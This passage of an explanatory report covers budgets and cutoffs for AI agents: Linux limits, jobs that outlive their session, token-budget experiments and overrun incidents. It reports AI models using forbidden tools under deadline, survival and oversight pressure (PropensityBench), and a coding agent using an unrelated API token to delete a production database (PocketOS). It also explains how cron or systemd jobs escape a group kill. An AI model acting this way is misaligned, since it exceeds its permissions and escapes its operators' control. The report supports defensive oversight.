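Neither condition holds if an outside program acts on what the ledger records. Suppose a shop sends a parcel when it sees a payment in ether. If the customer's transaction runs out of gas, the payment fails and the shop sends nothing. But once the payment has succeeded and the parcel is on its way, even a hard fork that cancelled the payment wouldn't bring the parcel back. An agent that calls a bank or a shipping company has the same problem from its first external effect, because the company doesn't wait to see whether the agent finishes within its budget.

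### Limits on one process

Operating systems limited programs long before blockchains did, but they usually don't undo what a stopped program has done. When Linux stops a process (a running program), it frees the process's memory and closes its files. Files the process deleted stay deleted, and Linux can't recall messages that have left the computer.

An operator can set a hard limit on a process's processor time, say 60 seconds, and Linux also allows a lower, soft limit. Linux signals the process at the soft limit, so that it can save its work, and kills it at the hard limit. Only time on the processor counts, so a process that is waiting for a reply needs a separate limit on clock time.

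The limit on processor time also applies to each process separately. A child process inherits its parent's limit, but its own count starts at zero. In the earlier example with three children per run, the first run and ten generations of descendants came to 88,573 runs. At 60 seconds each, they could use about 61 days of processor time without any run exceeding its limit.

Killing only a parent process leaves its children running. Linux assigns them a new parent, usually the first process started at boot. A child process can set an option to receive a signal when its parent dies, but this protects the operator only if the child sets it.

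The standard `timeout` command normally sends its stop signal to a whole process group, which includes any child processes that have not left it. A child process can leave by starting a new session, as many background services do for ordinary reasons.

### Limits on groups of processes

A program can also overwhelm a computer just by creating processes. In a fork bomb, every process keeps starting copies of itself. After 15 doublings there are 32,768 processes, long the usual maximum on Linux. Each copy may need very little memory or processor time, so limits on those resources can take effect too late. Once the process numbers run out, the administrator may be unable to start the program needed to stop the fork bomb.

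Unix systems can cap the number of processes each user runs. Once a user reaches the cap, new processes fail to start. But the cap covers everything the user runs, so one faulty job can use up the allowance and prevent the user from opening a text editor.

Linux control groups are more precise. An operator puts a process in a group, and every child it starts automatically belongs to the same group, even after its parent has ended. The group can have its own caps on memory and on the number of processes. Groups can contain subgroups, and everything in a subgroup also counts toward the limits above it, so the software doesn't have to divide the budget exactly. For example, if a group capped at 100 processes has three subgroups capped at 50 each, the subgroups still can't contain more than 100 between them.

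The processor limit of a control group slows the group down but never ends it. The limit might allow 50 milliseconds of processor time in every 100. A group that uses up its share pauses until it gets a new allowance in the next period, then continues. To cap the total at 60 seconds, a separate program has to read the group's running total and kill the group when it reaches the cap.

Killing the processes in a control group one by one can fail, because a process may start another after the operator has listed the processes to kill. Since 2021 Linux has offered a single command that kills everything in a control group and its subgroups, including processes that are just starting.

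### Jobs that outlive their session

Even this command doesn't affect a job that hasn't started yet. Unix systems have a background program called cron that starts other programs at set times. A user adds a line to a table, for example to run a script at 3 a.m. every day. At that time, cron starts the script as its own child process, even if the session in which the user added the line ended months earlier.

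The job therefore starts outside that session's control group, with a new count of processor time. Killing the whole group or restarting the computer doesn't delete the line in the table, because the table is stored on disk. The job runs every night until somebody removes the line or turns off cron.

Asking a background service to start a program immediately has a similar effect. On most Linux systems, a program called systemd manages the services, and users with permission can ask it to run a command. A process inherits its control group from its parent. Because the new process is a child of systemd, it belongs to a different group from the process that requested it.

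An administrator can block particular users from using cron. This makes sense for a program that has no reason to schedule anything, but it doesn't cover schedulers on other computers, such as a cloud provider's.

### Design rules for delegated runs

These systems support metering a group of runs together instead of each run separately. An operator can put an agent's programs in one control group, cap the number of processes and kill the group when its time is up. The group's processor time doesn't include calls to a language model on a provider's server, so those calls need their own shared meter. Every child run should draw on its parent's budget, as nested calls do on Ethereum.

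Scheduled jobs should count against the same budget. The agent can send its scheduling requests to a controller instead of writing to cron directly. The controller records which run scheduled the job, counts the job against that run's budget when the job starts, and deletes it if the operator cancels the task.

Where possible, an agent's changes should stay isolated until the task is complete. The agent can work on a temporary copy of a directory, and the operator's software can replace the original with the copy if the run succeeds or discard the copy if the run reaches its limit. The same method works for databases that support transactions. Payments and emails can't be discarded once sent, so they need their own limits beforehand, with compensating actions only as a fallback.

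GovernMental is a reason to plan for tasks that outgrow their budget. An agent that processes a growing customer list each night might finish easily in January but reach its cutoff every night from June onward. If it discards its work each time, it will use its full budget every night and never finish. The controller can detect this by comparing how far successive runs get. It can then ask a person to split the task or approve a larger budget, but it shouldn't raise the budget itself.

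## Experiments with AI agents under a budget

An operator who gives an AI agent a budget wants the software to stop the agent on time and the agent to get a reasonable amount done before then. Since 2025, several research teams have tested whether both happen, mostly by running agents on the same tasks under different limits.

### Coding problems with and without a contract

Ye and Tan tested their agent contracts, which fix an agent's resources in advance, on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote a Python program. A second ran it on test cases and either approved it or asked for a revision. The agents used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models and attempted every problem twice. The contract limited them to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, while without it they had no token limit and up to six rounds.

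| Result | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Average calls to the model | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 42 of 70 (60.0%) | 37 of 70 (52.9%) |

Under a contract, the agents used 90% fewer tokens and solved five fewer of the 70 problems. That loss isn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but a test this small can easily miss a real difference. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from a gain of 2 percentage points to a loss of 16.

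The token cap itself can't explain the savings, because no run under a contract reached it. Ye and Tan report a variance of 10.1 million for these runs, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A single run of 50,000 tokens would have contributed

(50,000 − 3,461)² / 70 ≈ 31 million

by itself.

The savings must therefore come from the lower limit on rounds, from the prompts, or from both. Only the agents under a contract received instructions about their budget and regular updates on how much they had used. Since the experiment changed the cap, the number of rounds and the prompts together, it can't show how much each contributed. Average token use per call also fell, from about 3,800 to about 770. Fewer rounds may explain part of this, because later calls often include the earlier conversation, but the prompts may also have led agents to write less.

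A cap would have made more difference to the runs without a contract. Their token use had a standard deviation of about 73,000, twice the average, so a few runs must have used far more than 50,000 tokens.

In a smaller test with 24 crisis messages, one agent without a contract kept evaluating its work and never submitted anything, while the agent with a contract completed the same task. Overall, the agents with contracts used 23% fewer tokens, and Ye and Tan found no significant difference in quality.

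A third test shows the downside of a tight time limit. Ye and Tan gave a model 50 logic puzzles under three settings, each with a different time limit and amount of reasoning.

| Time limit | Reasoning | Solved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | None | 70% | 26% |
| 60 seconds | Low | 76% | 14% |
| 90 seconds | Medium | 86% | 10% |

Assuming every timeout was scored as a failure, the model solved 35 of the 37 puzzles it finished under the shortest limit and 43 of the 45 it finished under the longest. Timeouts, rather than wrong answers, therefore account for most of the difference between the two limits.

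### Going over budget within one call

Ye and Tan also tested budgets for groups of agents. A researcher, an analyst and a report writer worked in sequence on 50 topics, with 100,000 tokens to share. The software never allocated more than the total, so Ye and Tan report no violations of their conservation law, but this result covers only the budgets the agents received, not the tokens they used. A correct program will always pass this test because it rejects any division that exceeds the total.

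In one of the 50 trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor could count the tokens only after each call. If it allows a new call whenever the agent is still below its budget B, and one call can use at most m tokens, then

total use < B + m.

Under this rule, the agent's last call must have used more than 16,000 tokens. An operator who needs a firm limit of 40,000 therefore has to stop the agent earlier or limit the size of each call.

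*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) compared five existing set-ups with a library that reserves the maximum cost of each call in advance. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 ran a task that kept retrying, with a fixed limit on its cost. All five set-ups went over the limit in 30 of 30 trials, while Khan's library never did.

The comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Three of the set-ups used the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen with limits on steps or turns, which don't take prices into account. A fourth, the LiteLLM proxy, tracked spending but checked it only after each call. Khan also switched off the model's random choices, so the 30 trials were almost identical and amount to little more than one observation per set-up. A further test of 160 runs at different levels of randomness provides better evidence, and in it the library neither exceeded the limit nor refused a call it should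 have allowed.

Keeping a single agent within budget doesn't require the library's programming language. Khan found that a four-line Python counter worked equally well when it used the same cost estimates. Ye and Tan's system also stayed within the limit in Khan's tests, where it checked the budget before each call.

Reserving the maximum leaves some of the budget unused. Khan added the library to Rig, a framework for building agents, and gave an agent 40 tasks and a limit of $0.05. The library allowed 22 tasks and refused 18. The agent spent $0.0404, about $0.0018 per task, so the remaining $0.0096 could have paid for about five more. The library refused them because it reserved about 5.6 times the actual cost of each call, or roughly $0.010, which was more than the agent had left. More accurate estimates leave less of the budget unused, but the most accurate method Khan tested added one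 to two seconds to each call.

The guarantee doesn't cover models that reason before they answer. Providers charge for these models' hidden reasoning tokens, but the usual limit on output length doesn't cap them. Khan gives OpenAI's o-series, Anthropic's extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1 as examples, and recommends using the provider's own limits on reasoning, with the library as a second safeguard. This is a large exception, because agents often use reasoning models for difficult tasks. The library also relies on the provider to report token use correctly.

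### Three agents with one counter

Khan's second experiment tested what happens when several agents use a budget at the same time. A parent agent started three children, each of which made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. Each call used 23 units, but the controller's advance estimate was 31. Khan compared five versions of the controller, with 30 trials each.

| Controller | Budget | Calls allowed | Units spent | Trials over budget |
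|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget divided among the children | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget divided among the children | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The first version failed because all three children checked the counter before any had recorded its usage. In the second version, a lock made checking the counter and reserving units a single operation. The first child reserved 31 units, which left 29, too few for either of the others.

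Dividing the budget of 60 among the three children gave each 20 units. That was less than the estimate, so the controller refused all three calls. With a budget of 100, each child had 33 units and could make its call. The last version behaved like the Python version with a lock, but its prompt was much shorter, so its call used only one unit.

These trials were also nearly identical, so the result shows how the fault works, not how often it occurs. Whether the fault appears also depends on the budget. Three calls use 69 units, so the version without a lock stays within any budget of 69 or more, and an operator who tests it only with budgets that large won't notice the fault.

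Khan's library makes this mistake difficult to write by using a feature of the Rust programming language that allows a program to use a value only once. After a program gives a budget to one child, it can't give the same budget to another. The compiler rejected all three faulty programs that Khan wrote to test this. The feature protects against programmers' mistakes with the budget but doesn't control what an agent does with the money. A correct lock achieves the same result.

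### Agents that can see their budget

The controllers in these tests work whether or not the agent knows its limit. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how knowing the limit changes an agent's behaviour. The agents answered difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages, with a separate limit on each tool. A run ended when the agent gave an answer or reached either limit.

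After every tool call, some agents also received a count of the searches and page visits they had used and how many remained. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions.

| Agent | Limit per tool | Correct answers | Average searches | Average pages opened | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents |
| No countdown | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0 cents |
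| No countdown | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents |
| Countdown | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents |

Without a countdown, the agent gained little from a larger limit. It used about 14 of 100 searches on average, because it usually stopped after settling on an answer or getting stuck. With a countdown and a limit of 10, it answered about as many questions correctly as it had with a limit of 100 and no countdown, at 31% lower cost.

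But the agent with the countdown spent 31% more than the agent with the same limit of 10 and no countdown. It used more of its allowance, searching slightly more often and opening almost twice as many pages, and got better results.

With a limit of 100, the countdown raised the score on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 14.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 12.2% to 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. The gains are small, but Liu and colleagues found an improvement for all three models on all three sets of questions. The countdown came with advice on how to search at different budget levels and an instruction to make the best use of the available resources, so some of the gain may be due to this advice rather than the numbers.

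Liu and colleagues also built a more elaborate agent that plans its searches, checks its answers and starts again if it has budget left. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check. The agent thus did better when it used up its budget. Using up the budget is harmless for web searches, but not for tasks that involve bookings or payments.

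### Deadlines, shortages and forbidden tools

An agent that is running out of time or money may also take a shortcut. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pressure makes models knowingly use a forbidden tool. Its 979 scenarios covered computer security, biology, chemistry and AI systems that copy themselves or gain resources. All the tools were simulated, so no model could cause real harm.

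In every scenario, the model had a task and two tools that could supposedly complete it, one safe and one dangerous. The instructions prohibited the dangerous tool and described the harm it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and the model learned that the error wasn't its fault. The model could keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

The model then received up to 12 messages that put it under increasing pressure. One series moved a deadline from more than six months away to less than an hour away. Another described a shortage of computing resources, ending with less than 1% of processing capacity and one tool call left. Four other series concerned money, the model's own survival, greater power and weaker oversight. A scenario counted as a failure if the model used the forbidden tool at any point.

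| Model | Failures without pressure | Failures with pressure | With pressure and a harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

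All six kinds of pressure increased the number of failures. Most models used the forbidden tool much more often when its name didn't sound dangerous, even though the description, the ban and the warning stayed the same (last column). Misunderstanding the rules doesn't explain this, because when Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they could use the forbidden tool, they said no in more than 99% of cases.

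The comparison probably overstates the effect of pressure. A model had up to 12 turns before the first pressure message and up to 156 by the end of the series, so it had many more chances to fail and saw the safe tool fail many more times. A model that gave up was sent the next message, and one that refused eleven times and gave in on the twelfth counted as a failure.

Some evidence still suggests that the messages themselves had an effect. With GPT-4o and the small model Qwen 3 8B, more than 90% of the forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message. The pressure also often appeared in the models' stated reasons for their choices. Researchers could separate the two effects by sending a control group the same number of neutral messages.

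These results suggest caution about telling an agent its limits in a delegated run. A countdown that reaches its last call resembles the final message about scarce resources, though without the threats and appeals to authority that made the pressure stronger. The agents in Liu and colleagues' experiment had only search tools, so they could not take a forbidden shortcut. Neither experiment shows what an agent does when it has both a plain countdown and a dangerous tool. An operator who uses a countdown should remove tools the agent must not use, since the models in PropensityBench sometimes used forbidden tools despite being told not to. The twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

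### How much an agent can do with a fixed number of tokens

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how the token budget affects the results of cyberattacks by AI models. It compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One range represents a company network, and an attack on it takes 32 steps.

With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, averaged 9.8. In the best single run, a model completed 22 steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

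The improvement follows a simple pattern. AISI found that each doubling of the budget B adds roughly the same amount to the success rate:

success ≈ a + k · log<sub>2</sub>(B),

where a and k depend on the model and the tasks. Going from 10 million to 20 million tokens therefore helps about as much as going from 50 million to 100 million. The pattern can't continue forever, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. AISI also warns that it made too few attempts to measure success rates precisely.

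The same pattern makes a token limit a weak way to hold back a capable agent. If the largest gain, 59%, applied to Opus 4.6, ten times as many tokens would raise its 9.8 steps to about 15.6, a gain of 5.8 steps. If each tenfold cut below 10 million tokens removed the same 5.8 steps, an operator would have to cut the budget about 25-fold, to 400,000 tokens, to hold Opus 4.6 to GPT-4o's 1.7 steps. This is a rough estimate, since the relationship may change at small budgets.

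Later models finished the whole attack. AISI reports that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and it notes that capabilities can rise noticeably between versions of the same model. An operator may therefore get a more capable agent without choosing a new model.

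A broader study found similar effects outside computer security. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. It allowed 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, at least ten times the usual limits in published tests. When a conversation got too long for the model to read, the software replaced its earlier parts with a summary. Models could also submit new answers after a wrong one. Each model made five attempts at every task under each set of conditions.

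Larger budgets considerably improved results in mathematics, on expert questions and on command-line tasks. At large budgets, newer models usually solved harder tasks than older ones and solved them more reliably. A test with a small budget can therefore understate the difference between model generations. In AISI's tests of narrower computer-security tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million.

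McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Separate attempts worked best for questions that a model could answer without tools, and helped least on tasks where the model worked in an environment that kept its changes, such as a set of files. A limit on each run therefore restricts the second kind of task more, if every run starts afresh.

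More tokens don't help with every task. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, they help most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code. They make little difference when feedback is missing or late. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. Many of AISI's tests also gave the model feedback on whether it had succeeded, which is often harder for agents to get in everyday use.

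The Decoder also reports that an agent's token use rises with the time a human expert would need, based on 211 software tasks from METR, a research institute that tests AI systems, and 78 computer-security tasks from AISI. The relationship follows a power law, so each doubling of the human time multiplies the expected number of tokens by the same factor. A token limit therefore roughly limits how long a task an agent can finish, measured in human working time.

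That limit in human time can change even if the number of tokens stays the same. Suppose an operator chose a budget of 10 million tokens because GPT-4o never got far into a network with it. With Opus 4.6, the same budget allows almost six times as many steps. A dollar limit can also loosen when tokens get cheaper, since the agent can use twice as many if the price halves. Both changes let the agent do more useful work, but they also let it reach harmful actions that the cutoff used to prevent.

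An operator should therefore retest a limit whenever the model or its price changes. The test should cover the agent's whole allowance, including the budgets of its child runs and of any later runs that can continue its work.

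## Records of budget overruns in deployed agents

Users often learn from the bill that a limit failed or that they never had one, and some report the problem on GitHub. Khan collected such reports for *Token Budgets*, the paper that also tested the Rust library. The catalogue has 110 entries from 21 projects, dated 2023 to 2026, and Khan counts 63 as confirmed overruns. Of the other 47, 28 show a developer acknowledging that a budget feature is missing or broken, 14 are requests for such a feature, and five are borderline.

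The catalogue shows that overruns recur in independently developed software, but not how common they are, because Khan selected projects partly for having the problem.

### How Khan found and sorted the reports

A project qualified if at least 1,000 GitHub users had bookmarked it and it either offered a cost or token limit or had a report about runaway spending. Khan searched these projects for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". The first search returned about 950 candidates. A language model filtered these and a person read the rest, which left 76 entries. Khan's second search, done by hand, kept about 83% of its candidates and added 33 entries.

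The dates in the paper conflict. Khan says the two searches, which produced 109 entries, took place in the summer and autumn of 2025, but dates 15 of the 110 entries to 2026.

To test whether the selection had created the pattern, Khan also examined 20 projects chosen by popularity. Khan read 186 of their 3,461 reports and found 63 that met the criteria (the match with the 63 confirmed overruns is a coincidence). These came from 12 of the 20 projects, and the main kinds of failure were the same. This is better evidence that the problem is widespread, although only one person coded the reports and only about 25 of the 63 had evidence from a full discussion. The reports still don't establish a failure rate, because a project with one reported overrun may have thousands of users who never had one.

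Surveys of company spending don't measure how often agents overrun their budgets either. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build a Production-Safe Agent Loop* cites a 2026 FinOps Foundation survey in which 73% of enterprises reported AI costs above their original projections. But costs can exceed a projection because people use a product more than expected.

A second rater labelled the catalogue's entries without seeing the first labels. There were four labels: fixed bug, unfixed bug, developer's comment and feature request. The raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, a sample slightly larger than the final catalogue because some entries changed during the work. Khan reports this as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

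κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>).

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. With p<sub>o</sub> = 0.894 and p<sub>e</sub> of about 0.35, kappa is 0.837, which is high.

That score doesn't validate the count of 63 confirmed overruns, because Khan arrived at that count through a separate sorting. The labels mark 82 entries as bugs, 27 fixed and 55 unfixed. Khan acknowledges that filtering the published data by label won't reproduce the separate sorting, and that the line between an unfixed bug and a feature request is a matter of convention. For example, a user who asks "Can we control the cost?" may be reporting an overrun or requesting a feature.

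### What went wrong

Khan also sorted all 110 entries by how the cost arose.

| Cause | Entries | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps retrying | 27 | 12 |
| Costs are missing or hard to see | 22 | 9 |
| The text sent to the model keeps growing | 13 | 7 |
| Stored data multiplies | 13 | 5 |
| The software has no suitable budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| An agent delegates work to several others | 11 | 6 |
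| The software silently drops settings meant for the model provider | 6 | 3 |
| Images or other media inflate the cost | 6 | 2 |

These counts are rough. When a second rater sorted the same entries, the kappa was only 0.44, which corresponds to agreement on about 53% of entries if both raters used each group equally often. They agreed best on poor cost visibility (0.78) and on images and other media (0.65). Many overruns also have several causes. For example, an agent that keeps retrying may send a longer text each time.

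freeCodeCamp's guide describes how retries become expensive. An agent that fails often rereads the whole history before it tries again, so if the first attempt takes 100 tokens, the second takes 200. If this pattern continues, n attempts use

100 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 50n(n + 1)

tokens. Ten attempts use 5,500 tokens, and a hundred use 505,000. An operator who raises the limit on attempts from 10 to 100 therefore allows about 92 times the cost.

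### Three entries from the catalogue

One entry concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When a conversation gets too long, the program replaces earlier parts with a summary, which is called compaction. Khan describes a loop involving compaction that cost one user $235 in four days. Developers patched it within two days. The catalogue contains a second report of the same pattern, which links to at least ten more filed between August and December 2025.

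A $10 limit per run might not have prevented the $235 loss. If the user started six runs a day and each cost just under $10, none would have reached the limit. At the average rate of spending, a $50 limit for the whole week would have stopped the spending on the first day.

The largest loss in the catalogue is about $2,150. A user of Danswer, an open-source program that answers questions from a company's documents, reported it as unintended spending. This report accounts for most of the money lost in the catalogued cases, and Khan rightly draws no conclusion from it about typical losses.

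The third entry shows that one step can be expensive. In Mastra, a framework for building agents, a second model can observe the agent and record what it does. During runs with many tool calls, a single call to this observer used up to 2 million tokens, which would cost $6 at an assumed price of $3 per million. A limit on the agent's steps wouldn't prevent this, and neither would a token budget that counts only the agent's own calls. The controller has to check the length of the text before sending it to any model.

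In the 27 entries that Khan labelled as fixed, developers often fixed the reported fault quickly, sometimes on the same day. One report about smolagents, a framework from Hugging Face, had been open for more than 13 months. Khan found no case in which someone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it, but a collection of overruns is unlikely to include one, because users have little reason to report a limit that worked.

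### The $47,000 loop

The best-known overrun cost $47,000, more than twenty times the biggest loss in Khan's catalogue. According to Ye and Tan, two agents in a group of four kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days in late 2025, and the team found out from the bill. Ye and Tan open their paper with this story and later call runaway costs the "$47K problem".

The accounts of this incident don't confirm each other, because they all go back to one of the people involved. *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, an article on the developer site DEV Community, traces the story to a Medium post that the news site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. Okodi's *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working* names Teja Kusireddy as the engineer who made the incident public. Ye and Tan's only source for the story is the Tech Startups article, dated 14 November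 2025, which they credit to Kusireddy.

ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarizes the account as a case study from GetOnStack, which was developing a platform for running groups of agents that would include spending caps and loop limits. ZenML notes that the account is partly a sales pitch and that nobody has independently checked the company's claims about its product. The account of the failure may still be true, but GetOnStack had a reason to make the failure sound expensive.

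The figures don't add up either. ZenML gives the cost of model calls for each of the four weeks:

$127 + $891 + $6,240 + $18,400 = $25,658.

Okodi attributes the remaining $21,342 of the $47,000 to infrastructure and computing costs, but offers no evidence. This explanation is also hard to reconcile with ZenML's summary, in which the much larger infrastructure the team built afterwards cost about $800 a month before any agents ran. *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* attributes the whole sum to model calls.

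The loop also can't have caused the whole rise in costs. It lasted eleven days, so if it ended with the fourth week, it began in the middle of the third. Costs had already risen sevenfold from the first week to the second. More users, longer texts or an earlier fault could have caused that earlier rise.

Later writers added some of the details. *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* notes that the Medium post mentions only four agents built with LangChain, a toolkit for language-model applications, while Tech Startups gives them the roles of research, analysis, verification and summary. Okodi describes the verification agent repeatedly rejecting the analysis, but admits that the roles are illustrative and that this sequence is based on how such systems usually fail. Okodi was also building a product for monitoring agents.

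The basic event in the $47,000 story is plausible. In *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which twenty researchers tried to break agents that ran continuously on their own virtual machines, one loop lasted nine days. The story is therefore reasonable evidence that agents can keep each other running unnoticed, but weak evidence of how much that costs.

Another large figure has even less support. freeCodeCamp's guide repeats a second-hand claim that a recursive loop in Claude Code cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours in July 2025. The upper estimate is about three times the lower one.

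### What current products limit

Many agent frameworks let an operator limit the number of steps but not their cost. Khan reports that operators mistake these step counters for spending limits. In a test with a cap of $0.0054, agents that relied on such counters spent up to about $0.075, or 1,395% of the cap. At the same ratio, a $100 budget would lead to a bill of almost $1,400.

| Product | What the limit counts | Common budget for sub-agents | Date and source |
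|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Steps | None | 2026, Khan and Ye and Tan |
| CrewAI | Iterations | None | 2026, Khan and Ye and Tan |
| AutoGen | Turns | None | 2026, Khan and Ye and Tan |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns | None | 2026, Khan and Ye and Tan |
| Claude Code, when run from a script | Turns or dollars | Not specified in the option's description | April 2026, *CLI startup flags* |
| Anthropic's session cap | Dollars | Yes, for all threads in the session | 2026, Avilla's guide |

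"None" means Ye and Tan found no rule that keeps delegated work within the parent's budget. Agents may still share a turn counter, for example if they take turns in one conversation. But the counter doesn't limit cost if one agent's turns are much more expensive than another's.

Ye and Tan's comparison of eight frameworks, which relies mostly on documentation from 2025, lists AutoGen as having built-in timeouts and token limits. Microsoft has since been merging AutoGen into its Agent Framework, for which Bhardwaj and colleagues found no documented timeout or token limit that would stop a run in advance. The comparison also lists seven of the eight frameworks as having full token limits, without distinguishing a limit on one model call from a limit on a whole run. With a limit of 8,000 tokens per call, a run of a thousand calls can still use 8 million tokens.

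Ye and Tan found no cost budgets in any of the eight frameworks. Claude Code, which isn't among them, now has one. The September 2025 version of Anthropic's reference describes an option that limits the number of turns when Claude Code runs without a person typing replies. *CLI startup flags*, a list from April 2026, also includes a maximum dollar amount for model calls. Both options apply only in this non-interactive mode, so they don't limit ordinary conversations with the agent.

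The dollar option also applies to a single command, so a script that cron starts every night with a $5 limit can spend up to $150 in 30 days. The counters in the table likewise reset with each new run or session.

Operators can run a simple test to find out whether a product counts sub-agents' turns toward the parent's limit. They give the parent a limit of ten turns and ask it to start two sub-agents with eight short tasks each. If the sub-agents complete all 16 tasks, each in a separate turn, their turns don't count toward the parent's ten. The same test works for spending limits if the provider's bill lists every call.

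Another test checks for background processes, which on Linux can outlive the process that started them. The operator asks the agent to start a program that writes the time to a file every minute, then lets the agent reach its cutoff. If new lines keep appearing after that, the cutoff stopped the agent but not the program. The operator should repeat the test after updates, because a new version may handle background programs differently.

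A limit that counts the right thing can still be set badly or stop the agent at an awkward moment. Khan lists an example from the documentation of Pydantic AI, another agent framework, that failed because it exceeded the framework's own default token limit. Such a low default might lead users to switch the limit off. Another entry concerns agents that run out of turns in OpenAI's SDK. A developer on the project said of finishing these runs in an orderly way, "We don't have anything amazing here right now."

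### Which limits would have helped

Khan argues that a spending cap bounds the cost of all eight kinds of failure, whatever causes them. This is right if the cap covers all the spending and the controller knows the maximum cost of each call in advance. For some entries, the catalogue doesn't record how the work was divided into runs, so we can't tell from it exactly how many overruns a cap on each run would have stopped.

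Retry loops are the clearest case for a cap on each run. If all the attempts happen within one run, a counter stops them, and a dollar limit also accounts for each attempt costing more than the last. If the software starts a new run after every failure, the operator needs a limit on the whole series of runs.

Delegated runs more often need a shared limit, because total use can grow while every agent stays within its own limit. Even a shared counter can fail if several agents check it at the same moment, as happened in Khan's test with three agents.

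When the text an agent loads for each request can grow, the agent needs a limit on size or money instead of steps. ZenML describes agents that loaded whole sets of documents for every request and used 45,000 tokens each time instead of the expected 1,000. The daily cost was $1,350 instead of $30. The number of requests was as planned, so a limit on requests wouldn't have helped. A daily limit of $60 would have stopped the agents after about an hour, if their requests were spread evenly over the day.

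In other cases the operator had no suitable limit to set, or the limit didn't work. One report about Mastra describes a token limiter that didn't run on each pass through the agent's loop, so the text could grow between checks. A spending cap also fails when the software undercounts usage. If the software records only half of the tokens, a $100 cap allows $200 of spending. Khan cites several reports of missing usage figures in Pydantic AI. Operators therefore need to compare the counter with the provider's bill from time to time.

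Whether a cap on each run would have stopped the $47,000 loop depends on how the system divided its work. If the whole conversation was one run, Okodi's suggested limit of 50 steps would have ended it quickly. If every message started a new run, each run could have taken only one step, and the loop could have lasted eleven days without any run nearing the limit. A $500 weekly cap shared by all runs would have worked in either case. By ZenML's figures, the agents cost $127 in the first week and $891 in the second, so the cap would have stopped them in the second week.

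## Incidents in which the damage came before any cutoff

A spending cap limits the loss from an agent that overspends, because overspending is usually gradual, but an agent that deletes data can do all its damage in one step. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database that customers of PocketOS depended on, with a single request to the hosting provider. PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental businesses.

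### The deletion at PocketOS

The founder, Jer Crane, published his account on X the next day under the title *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When its login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (the storage unit that holds a database's files) at the hosting company Railway.

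To do this, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that authorizes requests to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent one request with the command `volumeDelete` and the ID of the volume that held the production database. Railway's system required no confirmation, and according to Crane the deletion took nine seconds.

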